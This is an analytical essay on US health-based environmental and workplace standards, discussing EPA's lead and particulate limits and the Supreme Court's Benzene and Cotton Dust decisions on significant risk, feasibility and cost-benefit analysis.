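By then researchers had linked lead to lower IQ in children with blood lead levels below 5 micrograms per deciliter, a sixth of the level EPA had once called safe. The average for young American children had fallen to 1.8 micrograms per deciliter. The new studies also suggested that each added microgram did more damage at low levels than at high ones.

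EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2008) therefore replaced the old calculation with one based on IQ. For children who live near sources of lead and breathe air at the limit, the agency estimated that each microgram of lead per cubic meter of air adds 7 micrograms per deciliter to their blood. This figure was higher than in 1978, partly because it included lead that settles from the air into dust and soil. Each microgram per deciliter lowers IQ by about 1.75 points. At the new limit of 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, the average loss in this group is 0.15 × 7 × 1.75, or about 1.8 points, which meets EPA's goal of keeping the loss below 2 points.

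The agency acknowledged that the science gave little guidance on that last choice. It wrote that public health experts had no accepted guidelines for how much IQ loss to prevent, and that the evidence contained no "bright line" pointing to a single limit. It said that lead in the air would ideally cause no IQ loss, but judged that a limit below 0.15 would be stricter than necessary. A court upheld the new limit in 2010, and EPA kept it in 2016, according to EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Lead (Pb)*.

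### Where no level is safe

A health-based mandate works best when a pollutant has a threshold, a concentration below which it harms nobody. EPA can then set the limit somewhat below the threshold. But scientists have found no clear threshold for most pollutants with national air standards. Coglianese and Marchant (2004) argue in *Shifting Sands* that the mandate then gives EPA no reason to set the limit at any particular level above zero. A stricter limit would always protect more people, and EPA may not reject one for costing too much. Since nobody wants to ban all emissions, EPA has to set a limit above zero for reasons it cannot state.

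Both men had worked on the industry side of the litigation over EPA's 1997 standards for ozone and fine particles, Marchant as a lawyer for the truckers and Coglianese on a brief to the Supreme Court. But their best evidence comes from EPA's own risk assessment. In 1997 the agency limited fine particles to an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter and a daily average of 65. It estimated that short-term exposure would kill 370 people a year in Philadelphia under the old rules, 310 under the new ones, and 110 if the daily limit were 25. In Los Angeles, the new standard would prevent 1,620 deaths a year from short-term and long-term exposure, and the stricter version would have prevented another 1,080.

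EPA said it did not understand the risk from occasional days of high pollution in otherwise clean areas well enough to justify a lower daily limit. Coglianese and Marchant point out that the agency had attributed most of the short-term risk to the many days with low or moderate pollution. It had also relied on studies that found deaths at those levels. EPA treated these studies as solid evidence of harm above its chosen limit but too uncertain below it.

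Oren (1999) quotes two contradictory remarks by EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, about how she chose the standards. In December 1996 she said that "the real question is one of judgment". In the other remark she said that science, not judgment, decided the matter.

EPA argues that the act does not require zero risk. It considers how severe an effect is, how many people it threatens and how strong the evidence is, and stops tightening the standard when the remaining risk no longer seems to call for more protection. These factors give the agency a basis for its decisions, since a slight, temporary loss of lung function in a few people is a weaker case for action than a heart attack. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who defended the standards, added that EPA had only failed to prove that a safe level of ozone or particles exists, and had never found that they do harm all the way down to zero.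 She also argued that some of the effects at low levels might not be "adverse". Coglianese and Marchant reply that premature death is certainly adverse, and that EPA predicted deaths at levels below its own limit. Their reply seems right for fine particles, but Heinzerling's argument works better for the milder effects of ozone.

*Rethinking Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Guzy, 2016) offers a more practical defense. Guzy, a former general counsel of EPA, thinks the standards have protected health well and rejects the idea that cost secretly influences them. The first point does not depend on the second, because a limit can do a great deal of good even if the agency cannot fully explain why it is not stricter.

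But a mandate that seems to require zero risk can also discourage an agency from acting. Until the 1990 switch to technology-based limits, the Clean Air Act required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". Most of these pollutants were carcinogens with no known safe threshold, so EPA feared that listing one would commit it to closing whole industries. It had listed only eight by 1988 (Mank 1994, *What Comes after Technology*). The D.C. Circuit tried to resolve the problem in its 1987 *Vinyl Chloride* decision, which held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". EPA had to determine an acceptable level of risk without considering cost, but could then consider cost when it added the margin of safety.

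Congress could also set the stopping point by writing a number into the statute. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, give the example of a law that limits dioxin in fish so that the average sport fisherman's added lifetime cancer risk is below one in a million. An agency could apply that test without considering cost. But legislators would have to defend the number, and the test works only where scientists can estimate the risk.

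### Weaker than cost-benefit analysis would support

Industry and environmental groups have both assumed that ignoring cost makes the standards stricter. Livermore and Revesz challenged this in *Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards* (2014). They compared EPA's limits with the cost-benefit analyses that the agency publishes but is not allowed to use in setting them, and found that most of the limits were weaker than the analyses would support. Ozone was an exception until 2015, when EPA revised the standard and published an analysis with lower cost estimates. After that, the pattern held for all five pollutants with usable data.

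The 2008 lead standard is one of their examples. These figures are the midpoints of EPA's estimates of yearly benefits minus costs, at two discount rates. A discount rate reduces the value of future benefits, and a higher rate reduces it more.

| Limit for lead | Net benefits at 3% | Net benefits at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $2,660 million | $539 million |
| 0.15 (adopted) | $3,825 million | −$60 million |
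| 0.10 | $4,855 million | −$205 million |

The strictest limit does best at a 3 percent discount rate, but the weakest does best at 7 percent. Livermore and Revesz average the two results, which favors the strictest limit, but an economist who preferred the 7 percent rate would conclude that EPA had gone too far. Their evidence on ozone is better because even at 7 percent, a limit of 65 parts per billion would have brought net benefits of about $6.5 billion a year outside California, compared with $3 billion for the limit of 70 that EPA adopted.

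One reason for the gap is that EPA considers each pollutant separately when it sets a health-based standard. Measures that reduce ozone also reduce fine particles, and about two-thirds of the health benefits in the ozone analysis came from reducing the particles. Another possible reason is that EPA worries about cost without saying so. In 1978 it rejected a high estimate of the lead from food and other sources partly because using it would have led to an "exceptionally stringent standard", an objection that is hard to understand if only health counts.

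Livermore and Revesz want EPA to work out both a health-based limit and a cost-benefit limit and adopt the stricter one. Katzen (2016), in *What Appears Obvious Is Not Necessarily So*, finds their evidence convincing. The legal obstacle is the Supreme Court's 2001 *American Trucking* ruling, which confirmed that EPA may not consider cost in setting these standards. Livermore and Revesz read it as barring only the use of cost to weaken a standard, and they expected judges to defer to EPA if it adopted that reading, but judges no longer owe EPA that deference. EPA also currently puts no dollar value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles. An analysis that leaves those benefits out will rarely support a stricter limit, so the proposal would do little under this practice.

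### The 2024 limit on fine particles

In February 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit on fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 9. It again estimated benefits far above costs, mostly from fewer deaths among adults. *Rethinking Air Quality Regulation* (2025), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the link between fine particles and deaths remains uncertain and that EPA's estimates hide large differences between regions. It criticizes both the evidence of harm, which EPA may consider under a health-based mandate, and the comparison with cost, which EPA is not allowed to consider.

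Kentucky, other Republican-led states and industry groups challenged the new limit in the D.C. Circuit. In November 2025 EPA, under a new administration, stopped defending it and asked the judges to strike it down. The agency argued that its previous leadership had tightened the limit without the thorough scientific review the act requires. This argument let EPA attack the standard without asking the court to accept cost as a reason.

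Some members of Congress want to change the mandate. A bill the House passed in 2017 would have let EPA consider technological feasibility as a secondary factor when several limits would protect health with an adequate margin of safety. A 2025 proposal would let it consider attainability instead. Either change would give EPA a lawful reason it could state publicly for setting a limit above zero. Unlike a comparison of costs and benefits, an attainability test would favor a weaker limit wherever a region would struggle to comply, even if the stricter limit would save enough lives to justify its cost.

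## Benzene and the requirement that a risk be significant

OSHA faced the same difficulty as EPA with substances that have no known safe level. Its policy in the 1970s was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, so it set the limit as low as the industry could feasibly go. The Supreme Court rejected this policy in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually known as the Benzene case. Since then, OSHA has had to show that a risk is significant before setting a standard to reduce it.

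### A limit without an estimate

For toxic materials, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires OSHA to set the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer "material impairment of health", even after a working lifetime of exposure. OSHA reasoned that if any dose of a carcinogen might cause cancer, only feasibility could justify a limit above zero.

Benzene is a liquid found in gasoline and many solvents, and workers breathe its vapor. OSHA had limited their exposure to 10 parts per million (ppm) since 1971, when the main concern was blood disorders other than cancer. By the mid-1970s researchers had shown that benzene causes leukemia, but mostly in people with very heavy exposure, such as Turkish shoemakers who breathed 150 to 650 ppm.

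The evidence near 10 ppm was much weaker. A government study of two Ohio factories found at least five times the expected rate of leukemia, and its interim report put exposures there at no more than 15 ppm. But other records showed levels well over 100 ppm at one of the plants, and OSHA conceded that it could not link the deaths to any particular exposure. A Dow Chemical study found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 deaths would be normal, and the three men had apparently breathed no more than 9 ppm. But all three had probably also worked with other possible carcinogens, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure.

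These gaps did not matter under OSHA's policy. When the agency proposed a limit of 1 ppm in 1977, it asked the public whether that was the lowest feasible level, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. The 1 ppm figure came from its research arm, which had first chosen it for a different chemical because simple instruments could not detect much less.

OSHA issued the final rule in February 1978. It expected companies to spend $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. OSHA said that the number of cancers prevented "may be appreciable" but that nobody could calculate it. An industry witness estimated that the rule would prevent at most two deaths every six years. OSHA rejected the estimate and added that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit in any event.

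### What the plurality required

Five justices voted to strike down the rule, but they did not all agree on why. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion, which lawyers call a plurality opinion because fewer than five justices joined all of it.

Stevens relied on the act's definition of a standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He inferred that OSHA must find a workplace unsafe before it issues a rule. He argued that a workplace can be "safe" without being "risk-free", because few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that a new limit would reduce it. The instruction to protect workers "to the extent feasible" applied only after OSHA had made both findings.

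Stevens also worried that OSHA's reading would let it impose costs up to the limit of what an industry could bear for any substance it judged to be a carcinogen, however small the risk. The agency's research arm had listed 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens, and he doubted that Congress would have granted so much power without clearly saying so. OSHA had not followed its own reading consistently. It excused workplaces below 0.5 ppm from medical tests, largely because the tests would do too little good for the money, even though its consultant had found them feasible.

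Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant" if regularly inhaling gasoline vapor carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Stevens left OSHA to draw the line within the millionfold range between them, conceding that this was largely a policy choice.

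The ruling also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had expected industry to prove that a safe level existed. Stevens held that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk. The burden matters because the side that bears it usually loses when the evidence is thin. Congress sometimes puts it on industry instead, as it did by requiring pesticide makers to show that their products are safe, but it had not done so for workplace chemicals.

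Stevens still tolerated a good deal of uncertainty, much as the *Ethyl* court had. OSHA could meet its burden without calculating an exact probability. It could use assumptions that erred toward overprotection, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the limit, and use the results to tighten the limit later.

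OSHA might have met this test using the industry's own estimate of two deaths every six years among roughly 30,000 workers. That is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The legal test concerns someone who breathes 10 ppm for a whole career, and that person's risk would have been higher, because many of the workers in the estimate breathed far less. OSHA lost largely because it had refused to say whether a risk of this size was significant.

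Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of the opinion, would also have required a rule's costs to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits. The plurality left that question open. But Powell did not think OSHA had to quantify the risk where no known method could produce a reasonable estimate. The four dissenters agreed with him on this point, so a majority of the Court rejected a strict requirement to quantify.

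### Marshall's dissent

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the dissenters, said the significant-risk requirement was the plurality's own invention. Congress routinely uses the phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate" in statutes, and courts had read it to require only a reasonable connection between a rule and the statute's purpose. Marshall objected that Stevens had used a general definition containing this phrase to override a specific command that "no employee" suffer material harm.

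The bill's history supported him. The definition was already in an early draft when senators complained that the draft seemed to demand a world without risk, and none of them suggested that the definition solved the problem. Instead, they changed "any impairment" to "material impairment", limited the command to toxic materials and harmful physical agents, and reworded the reference to feasibility. Stevens read these amendments as proof that Congress did not want to eliminate every risk. He was right about that, but the amendments show how Congress chose to limit OSHA, and they did not include a threshold of significant risk.

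Marshall objected on practical grounds that the evidence might not arrive for decades. Leukemia can appear from 2 to more than 20 years after exposure to benzene, and employers had kept few records of what workers breathed. Any estimate of the risk at low doses would depend on arbitrary assumptions about how risk falls as exposure falls. He predicted that the requirement would either paralyze OSHA or force it to "deceive the public" with speculative numbers. In the meantime, workers would stay exposed while the risk remained uncertain, although Congress had passed the act to protect them.

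Stevens replied that OSHA had declined to rely on an estimate of the risk partly because it thought only absolute safety was acceptable, not because it had tried to produce one and failed. This is a good answer for benzene, since OSHA later produced an estimate, but it does not help with dangers that have no comparable record of past harm. For those dangers, an agency would have to rely on expert judgment. Powell and the dissenters would have accepted this, and Stevens did not clearly rule it out.

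### The same limit nine years later

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) again cut the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm and added a short-term limit of 5 ppm. This time the agency had quantified the risk. It predicted that a career at 1 ppm would still kill 10 of every 1,000 workers, according to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (The Synergist, 2016), by a former safety director of the United Auto Workers. If risk is proportional to exposure, a career at 10 ppm would kill about 100 of every 1,000. The limit is still 1 ppm, according to eCFR, the online federal rulebook.

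Following Stevens's second example, OSHA now generally treats a risk of one death per 1,000 workers over a career as significant. OSHA may regulate a risk that high, but its limit does not have to bring the risk down to that level. The 1987 limit left a risk ten times as high because OSHA did not think industry could feasibly go lower. Similarly, OSHA (2006) estimated that its new limit for hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen that welders and chrome platers breathe, would leave 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, a risk it called "clearly significant".

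Marshall's fear was more justified for substances with less evidence. In 1985 OSHA considered the dust in cottonseed oil mills. Medical experts agreed that it had biological effects similar to those of the dust in cotton textile mills, which causes lung disease. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice, OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that a lower limit would substantially reduce. The need to show such a risk also helped defeat OSHA's 1989 rule on hundreds of substances.

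Boyd (2024) argues in *De-Risking Environmental Law* that formal risk assessment has mostly given opponents of regulation more to dispute. His main example is EPA, whose review of the cancer risk from dioxin has lasted more than 30 years and produced estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. The Benzene ruling interprets OSHA's statute and does not bind EPA, so it cannot have directly caused that delay, but the dioxin review shows how long an agency can spend looking for a risk estimate it can defend.

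*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, a study by researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimates that benzene exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987, while regulation was delayed, will eventually cause 30 to 490 leukemia deaths. It assumes that 9,600 workers breathed between 1 and 10 ppm and another 370 breathed more, and that a 45-year career at 10 ppm causes 44 to 152 leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The top of the range looks too high. Even if all 9,600 had breathed 10 ppm for nine years, the highest rate would give about 290 deaths (9,600 × 9/45 × 0.152), and the other 370 workers are unlikely to account for the remaining 200. The bottom of the range is about ten times the three deaths in nine years that the industry's estimate implies.

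The courts caused only part of this delay. The litigation ended in July 1980, and OSHA then took seven more years to replace the rule.

### Rehnquist and the nondelegation doctrine

Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the 1978 rule for a different reason. He thought the act's sentence on toxic materials violated the nondelegation doctrine because it gave OSHA no intelligible principle to follow. The Supreme Court has accepted some very general principles and found a delegation to an agency or the president too broad in only two cases, both in 1935.

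Rehnquist explained that the nondelegation doctrine makes elected representatives decide the most important questions of policy and gives courts a standard for testing an agency's decisions. In his view, Congress had faced a clear choice about toxic chemicals. It could have told OSHA to weigh lives against costs, or to protect lives until doing so would massively disrupt an industry. Instead it wrote "to the extent feasible", which he called "a legislative mirage, appearing to some Members but not to others".

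OSHA's conduct strengthened Rehnquist's case. It had refused to set stricter limits for industries that might have met them, because different limits would be hard to administer. He wrote that if "feasible" covered administrative convenience, it could cover any reason, including politics.

He would have struck down the sentence for every substance that had no known and feasible safe level. Until Congress acted, OSHA would have had to choose between a completely safe standard and no standard. For benzene, this would have ruled out both 10 ppm and 1 ppm as new limits under that section.

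Stevens used the same doctrine to support his narrower reading. He warned that the statute might be unconstitutional if it let OSHA regulate any risk, however small, and said that courts should prefer an interpretation that avoids this problem. His reading reduced OSHA's power but did not make the mandate much more precise, because the statute also does not say how large a risk must be to count as significant.

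### How specific a mandate must be today

No other justice joined Rehnquist's opinion. In *American Trucking* (2001), industry groups similarly argued that the Clean Air Act's phrase "requisite to protect the public health" gave EPA no basis for deciding where to set a limit for a pollutant with no safe level. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute. It said that Congress must give substantial guidance when an agency's standards affect the whole economy, but does not have to specify how much harm is too much. The Court also held that an agency cannot make an overly vague statute constitutional by limiting its own discretion.

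A general contractor later challenged OSHA's power after being fined $10,000 over a catwalk injury. According to Justia's summary of *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* (2023), the company argued that the only limit on OSHA's safety standards was that they be "reasonably necessary or appropriate", the same words Stevens had interpreted. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the act, with one judge dissenting. According to SCOTUSblog's *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on July 2, 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the intelligible-principle test does too little to keep lawmaking in Congress.

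The Court kept that test by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned fees that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to raise "sufficient" money, and the challengers wanted a numerical cap. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress had to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and that "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito.

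Under these rulings, a risk mandate has to identify the danger and state a test that limits the agency. Words such as "requisite", "feasible" or "significant" are enough, and the statute does not have to set a numerical level of acceptable risk. A law that let an agency reduce any danger in any industry however it liked would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

But a court can uphold a vague mandate and still read it as giving an agency less power than the legislature intended. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that an emergency-powers law did not authorize the president to impose tariffs, but left the law in force. Stevens had likewise narrowed OSHA's power without striking down any part of its statute. Marshall pointed out that Congress could reverse the benzene decision by amending the statute, but Congress has never done so.

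## Cotton dust and protection as far as feasible

Once OSHA has shown that a toxic substance poses a significant risk, its statute requires it to protect workers "to the extent feasible". The Benzene ruling left open whether a limit that an industry can afford must also be worth what it costs. The Supreme Court answered that question a year later in a case about cotton mill dust. Lower courts worked out what OSHA must prove to show that a limit is feasible.

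### Brown lung and the 1978 standard

People who breathe cotton dust at work can develop byssinosis, a lung disease called brown lung in its severe forms. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981) describes how it usually progresses. In the first few years, workers' chests feel tight and they are short of breath on Mondays, after a weekend away from the mill. Later the symptoms appear on other days too, and eventually all the time, even away from the dust. At its worst the disease is irreversible, resembles emphysema and can contribute to death from heart failure. A 57-year-old retired mill worker testified to being too short of breath to go to church.

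At least 35,000 current and former cotton workers, or 1 in 12, had the most disabling form of the disease. Doctors in England had described it in the 1820s, but Americans did not recognize it as a hazard in their own mills until the early 1960s. The first federal limit, set in 1968, allowed government contractors 1,000 micrograms of total dust per cubic meter of air, and OSHA later applied it to the whole industry.

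In June 1978 OSHA replaced this with limits on the finer dust that workers can inhale. It allowed 200 micrograms per cubic meter in yarn making, 750 in weaving and 500 in other cotton processes. Mills had four years to comply, mainly by installing ventilation and changing how they cleaned. Until then, they had to provide respirators.

OSHA had good data on how byssinosis varied with exposure. At 500 micrograms, about 25 percent of yarn workers would have at least the mildest grade of the disease, and at 200 about 13 percent would. The textile union wanted a limit of 100, but OSHA decided that the industry lacked the technology to reach it. In weaving, OSHA thought that dust controls might not work "even with massive expenditures", which was one reason it set a much weaker limit there. The industry proposed 500 for yarn making. This would have changed little, because in many of those operations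 500 micrograms of fine dust roughly equals the 1,000 micrograms of total dust that the old limit allowed.

OSHA estimated that compliance would cost $656.5 million, including $543 million for equipment in textile mills. Its contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, had put the mills' equipment at $1.1 billion. OSHA rejected that figure partly because it covered machines that processed only synthetic fibers, which give off no cotton dust. It took the $543 million from a study done for the industry by two executives at companies that made dust-control equipment. The study assumed weaker limits than OSHA adopted, such as 500 micrograms instead of 200 for spinning. This would make its estimate too low, but OSHA argued that the estimate was too high for other reasons and that the errors would roughly cancel out.

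### The balance Congress had already struck

The industry argued that OSHA also had to show that the reduction in risk was significant in light of its cost. Its lawyer, Robert Bork, made this case to the justices on January 21, 1981, the day after Ronald Reagan became president. The new administration, which favored cost-benefit analysis, soon asked the Court to send the standard back to OSHA for reconsideration. The Court refused and in June upheld nearly all of the standard by five votes to three.

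Justice William Brennan wrote the opinion. Stevens, who had written the main opinion in the Benzene case, joined it. Powell, the only justice who had said in that case that costs must bear a reasonable relationship to benefits, took no part.

The parties disagreed about the meaning of "to the extent feasible" in section 6(b)(5) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the provision on toxic materials also at issue in the Benzene case.

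Brennan started with the dictionary, which defines "feasible" as "capable of being done". Under that definition, the statute requires OSHA to protect workers' health as far as possible. Congress had therefore already decided how to balance costs against benefits, by putting workers' health ahead of every other consideration except those that made protection unachievable. If OSHA did its own balancing and reached a different result, it would be overruling Congress.

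He then used other statutes to show that Congress usually says so when it wants an agency to weigh costs against benefits. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allows projects only if the benefits "are in excess of the estimated costs". His best example was a 1978 law on offshore drilling, which requires the safest technology that is "economically feasible", except where the added benefits are clearly too small to justify the added costs. The exception would be pointless if "feasible" already required that comparison.

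The industry also relied on the act's general definition of a standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safety, the words Stevens had used to require a significant risk. Brennan answered with an example in which cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms and feasibility supported 500. If OSHA had to satisfy both tests, it would always end up with the weaker limit, and the instruction to protect workers as far as feasible would have no effect. He accepted that the definition might rule out pure waste. If one respirator protected a worker as well as five, OSHA could not demand five merely because the employer could afford them.

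The congressional debates generally supported Brennan, though he conceded they were "not crystal clear". Senators had added "feasible" so that the bill would not demand absolute safety, but they knew the act would be expensive. Senator Ralph Yarborough said they were talking about people's lives, "not the indifference of some cost accountants".

The Court held only that the act does not require cost-benefit analysis. Rehnquist, in dissent, took this to mean that OSHA could still choose to use it. But Brennan's reasoning goes further than the holding, allowing OSHA to study costs and benefits but not to weaken a feasible limit because the benefits look too small. He also left OSHA free to compare costs and benefits when it decides which hazards to regulate first.

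### The dissents

Justice Potter Stewart would have struck down the standard without deciding what "feasible" meant. He argued that OSHA could not know that the industry could afford the standard without a fair idea of its cost, and that OSHA had no cost estimate for the limits it had adopted. He called it a "remarkable non sequitur" to treat an overestimate of the cost of a weaker standard as a reliable estimate for a stricter one.

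Stewart was right about the logic, since nothing showed that the two errors were the same size. But the industry had withheld some of the data OSHA needed for a better estimate, and the exact figure mattered less than he suggested. The Research Triangle Institute had also studied a stricter version of the standard, which set a limit of 200 micrograms everywhere and would have cost an estimated $2.7 billion. It concluded that even this version would not seriously threaten the industry as a whole. The standard would therefore have been feasible even if it had cost four times OSHA's estimate.

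Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, repeated his view from the Benzene case that the provision was unconstitutionally vague. He added that if Congress had been forced to choose whether to require, allow or forbid cost-benefit analysis, no bill would have passed. Brennan replied that people often argue for more than one reading of a statute and that this does not make it invalid.

The industry did win on one point, the pay guarantee for workers who could not wear respirators. OSHA had required mills to move these workers to less dusty jobs, where possible, without cutting their pay. It justified the guarantee mainly as a matter of fairness, and the Court set it aside because the act lets OSHA protect health and safety, not correct unfairness in general. OSHA's lawyers had a better reason, that workers would hide their symptoms if reporting them meant a pay cut, but the agency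 had not given it when it issued the rule.

### What OSHA has to prove

The Supreme Court did not decide how much economic damage makes a standard infeasible. It accepted OSHA's finding that cotton companies would stay profitable and competitive in the long run, and left open whether OSHA could adopt a standard that threatened their long-run profitability and competitiveness. The working definition of economic feasibility comes from lower courts, mainly from the D.C. Circuit's *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), which reviewed OSHA's limit on lead in workplace air. Judge Wright, who wrote *Ethyl* and *Lead Industries*, also wrote this opinion.

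A standard is technologically feasible if there is a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet the limit in most of its operations through engineering controls, such as ventilation, and changes in work practices, without relying on respirators. To show this, OSHA can point to equipment already in use, or to equipment that engineers have conceived and could probably perfect before the deadline. A standard is still feasible if no firm can meet the limit in a few operations. Employers must then reduce exposure in those operations as far as they can and use respirators to protect workers from what remains.

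A standard is economically feasible if its costs are unlikely to threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry. OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of those costs and compare them with the industry's profits and its ability to raise prices. A standard can be feasible even though some companies may close. In an earlier decision, the D.C. Circuit explained that an employer might fail because it had lagged behind its competitors in protecting workers, and that the act does not guarantee its survival. Competitive structure matters because an industry could survive a rule but end up controlled by two or three large companies.

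Wright did not ask for much proof, writing that OSHA could not let workers suffer "while it awaits the Godot of scientific certainty". He admitted that the test is somewhat circular, because OSHA may not find out whether a new control works until it has ordered companies to install it. He was willing to risk mistakes because employers could seek relief later. A company that could not get equipment in time could ask for a temporary exemption of up to three years, and one facing a penalty could argue that the limit had proved impossible for it or its whole industry to meet.

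### Lead and silica

The lead standard was a harder test of the feasibility mandate than cotton dust. At least 800,000 workers in more than 40 industries breathed lead on the job, and in November 1978 OSHA cut the limit from 200 micrograms per cubic meter of air to 50. The agency wanted to keep workers' blood lead at or below 40 micrograms per 100 grams, but its model predicted that about 29 percent of exposed workers would still be above that level at the new limit. Some evidence on reproductive harm suggested a goal of 30, but OSHA thought this might not be feasible.

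OSHA examined each industry separately. Most had so little lead in their air that simple controls would be enough. Five, including smelters and battery makers, needed major changes, and many of their plants had never tried even basic controls. OSHA gave industries from one to ten years to meet the limit without respirators, depending on what was feasible for them. To judge what technology could achieve, it relied heavily on a few experts, notably Melvin First of Harvard, who testified that plants could meet the limit if they used every available control together.

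The court upheld most of the standard, including a guarantee of pay for workers whom employers removed from lead exposure for medical reasons. It accepted OSHA's feasibility findings for ten industries and sent the rest back for more work. In 1991, six industries were still challenging OSHA's revised findings in the D.C. Circuit.

Courts still use the same tests. In 2016 OSHA lowered its limit for crystalline silica, a dust from cutting stone and concrete that causes lung disease and cancer, to 50 micrograms per cubic meter. The old limits were about 100 in general industry and 250 in construction. OSHA found that workers would still face a significant risk at 50, but that a limit of 25 was not technologically feasible. To judge economic feasibility, it used a rule of thumb that costs below 1 percent of an industry's revenue and below 10 percent of its profits are unlikely to threaten the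 industry's survival.

Foundries, brick makers, builders, and oil and gas companies that used silica sand in fracking sued, but the D.C. Circuit rejected all of their challenges in December 2017 in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. OSHA*. Unions won on a point similar to one in the cotton dust case. The court held that OSHA had not adequately explained why it left out pay protection for workers whose doctors recommended removing them from the dust.

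OSHA also estimated that the silica rule would save more than 600 lives a year and that its benefits would exceed its costs by about $7.7 billion a year. The agency could not have used these figures to choose the limit, but in this case a cost-benefit mandate would also have supported a large reduction.

### What compliance really cost

The feasibility test depends on cost forecasts. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress, compared several of OSHA's forecasts with what happened in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). The report examined eight standards, five of them on toxic substances. Both figures in each row of the table are in the same year's dollars.

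| Standard | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million for equipment | At most $20 million by early 1994 |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year |

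The cotton dust figures are yearly costs, including equipment costs spread over the equipment's life, so they cannot be compared with the $656.5 million total in the Supreme Court case. Mills spent about 30 percent of what OSHA had predicted. OSHA had overestimated the number of exposed workers, but its larger error was assuming that mills would add enclosures and ventilation to their old machines. Instead, many companies under pressure from foreign competitors bought modern machines that ran faster, needed less labor and produced less dust.

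This makes the standard look cheaper than OSHA expected, but that is partly because foreign competition was forcing textile companies to modernize anyway. Otherwise, they might have spent much closer to the predicted amount. OSHA had discussed modernization before it issued the standard but did not base its cost estimate on it. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a better forecast would have changed the limits much.

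The standard seems to have worked well. The same study reports that severe respiratory disease fell from 20 percent of textile workers to about 1 percent. OSHA had expected 13 percent of yarn workers to have at least mild byssinosis at the new limit. The studies may have counted different grades of disease, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but the drop is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

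The lead figures have a different explanation. Secondary smelters, which recover lead from scrap such as old car batteries, spent little because most of them never met the limit. In the mid-1990s most were still above even the old limit of 200 micrograms. OSHA had put its hopes in the Bergsoe smelter, a new design, but the only American plant to use it went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The price of lead fell sharply after 1979, and many small smelters closed. Those that survived relied mostly on respirators and hygiene, and OSHA did not strictly enforce the requirement for engineering controls. Workers' blood lead still fell appreciably, partly because lead in the general environment had declined.

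So the smelters are poor evidence that regulation costs less than agencies predict. The standard for them may not have been feasible, or at least not by OSHA's deadline. The vinyl chloride case is much stronger evidence, because the main industries met a limit of 1 part per million within about 18 months after manufacturers and OSHA's own consultant had called it infeasible.

The study attributes OSHA's high estimates partly to the law. Because a court will check whether substantial evidence supports a finding of feasibility, OSHA prefers to assume that employers will use conventional equipment whose performance and price it can document. This makes its findings easier to defend, but it can also make the limits too weak, because OSHA may overlook cheaper ways to meet stricter limits. The study found that in a few of the cases, more attention to new technology might have justified more protection.

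### The case against feasibility

Masur and Posner (2010), law professors who prefer cost-benefit analysis, argue in *Against Feasibility Analysis* that the feasibility test leads to both too much and too little regulation and should have no place in government. They base their argument on one OSHA rule and one EPA rule. Driesen (2011) defends the test in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*.

Their basic objection is that, once OSHA has shown a significant risk, the test takes no account of how large a benefit is.

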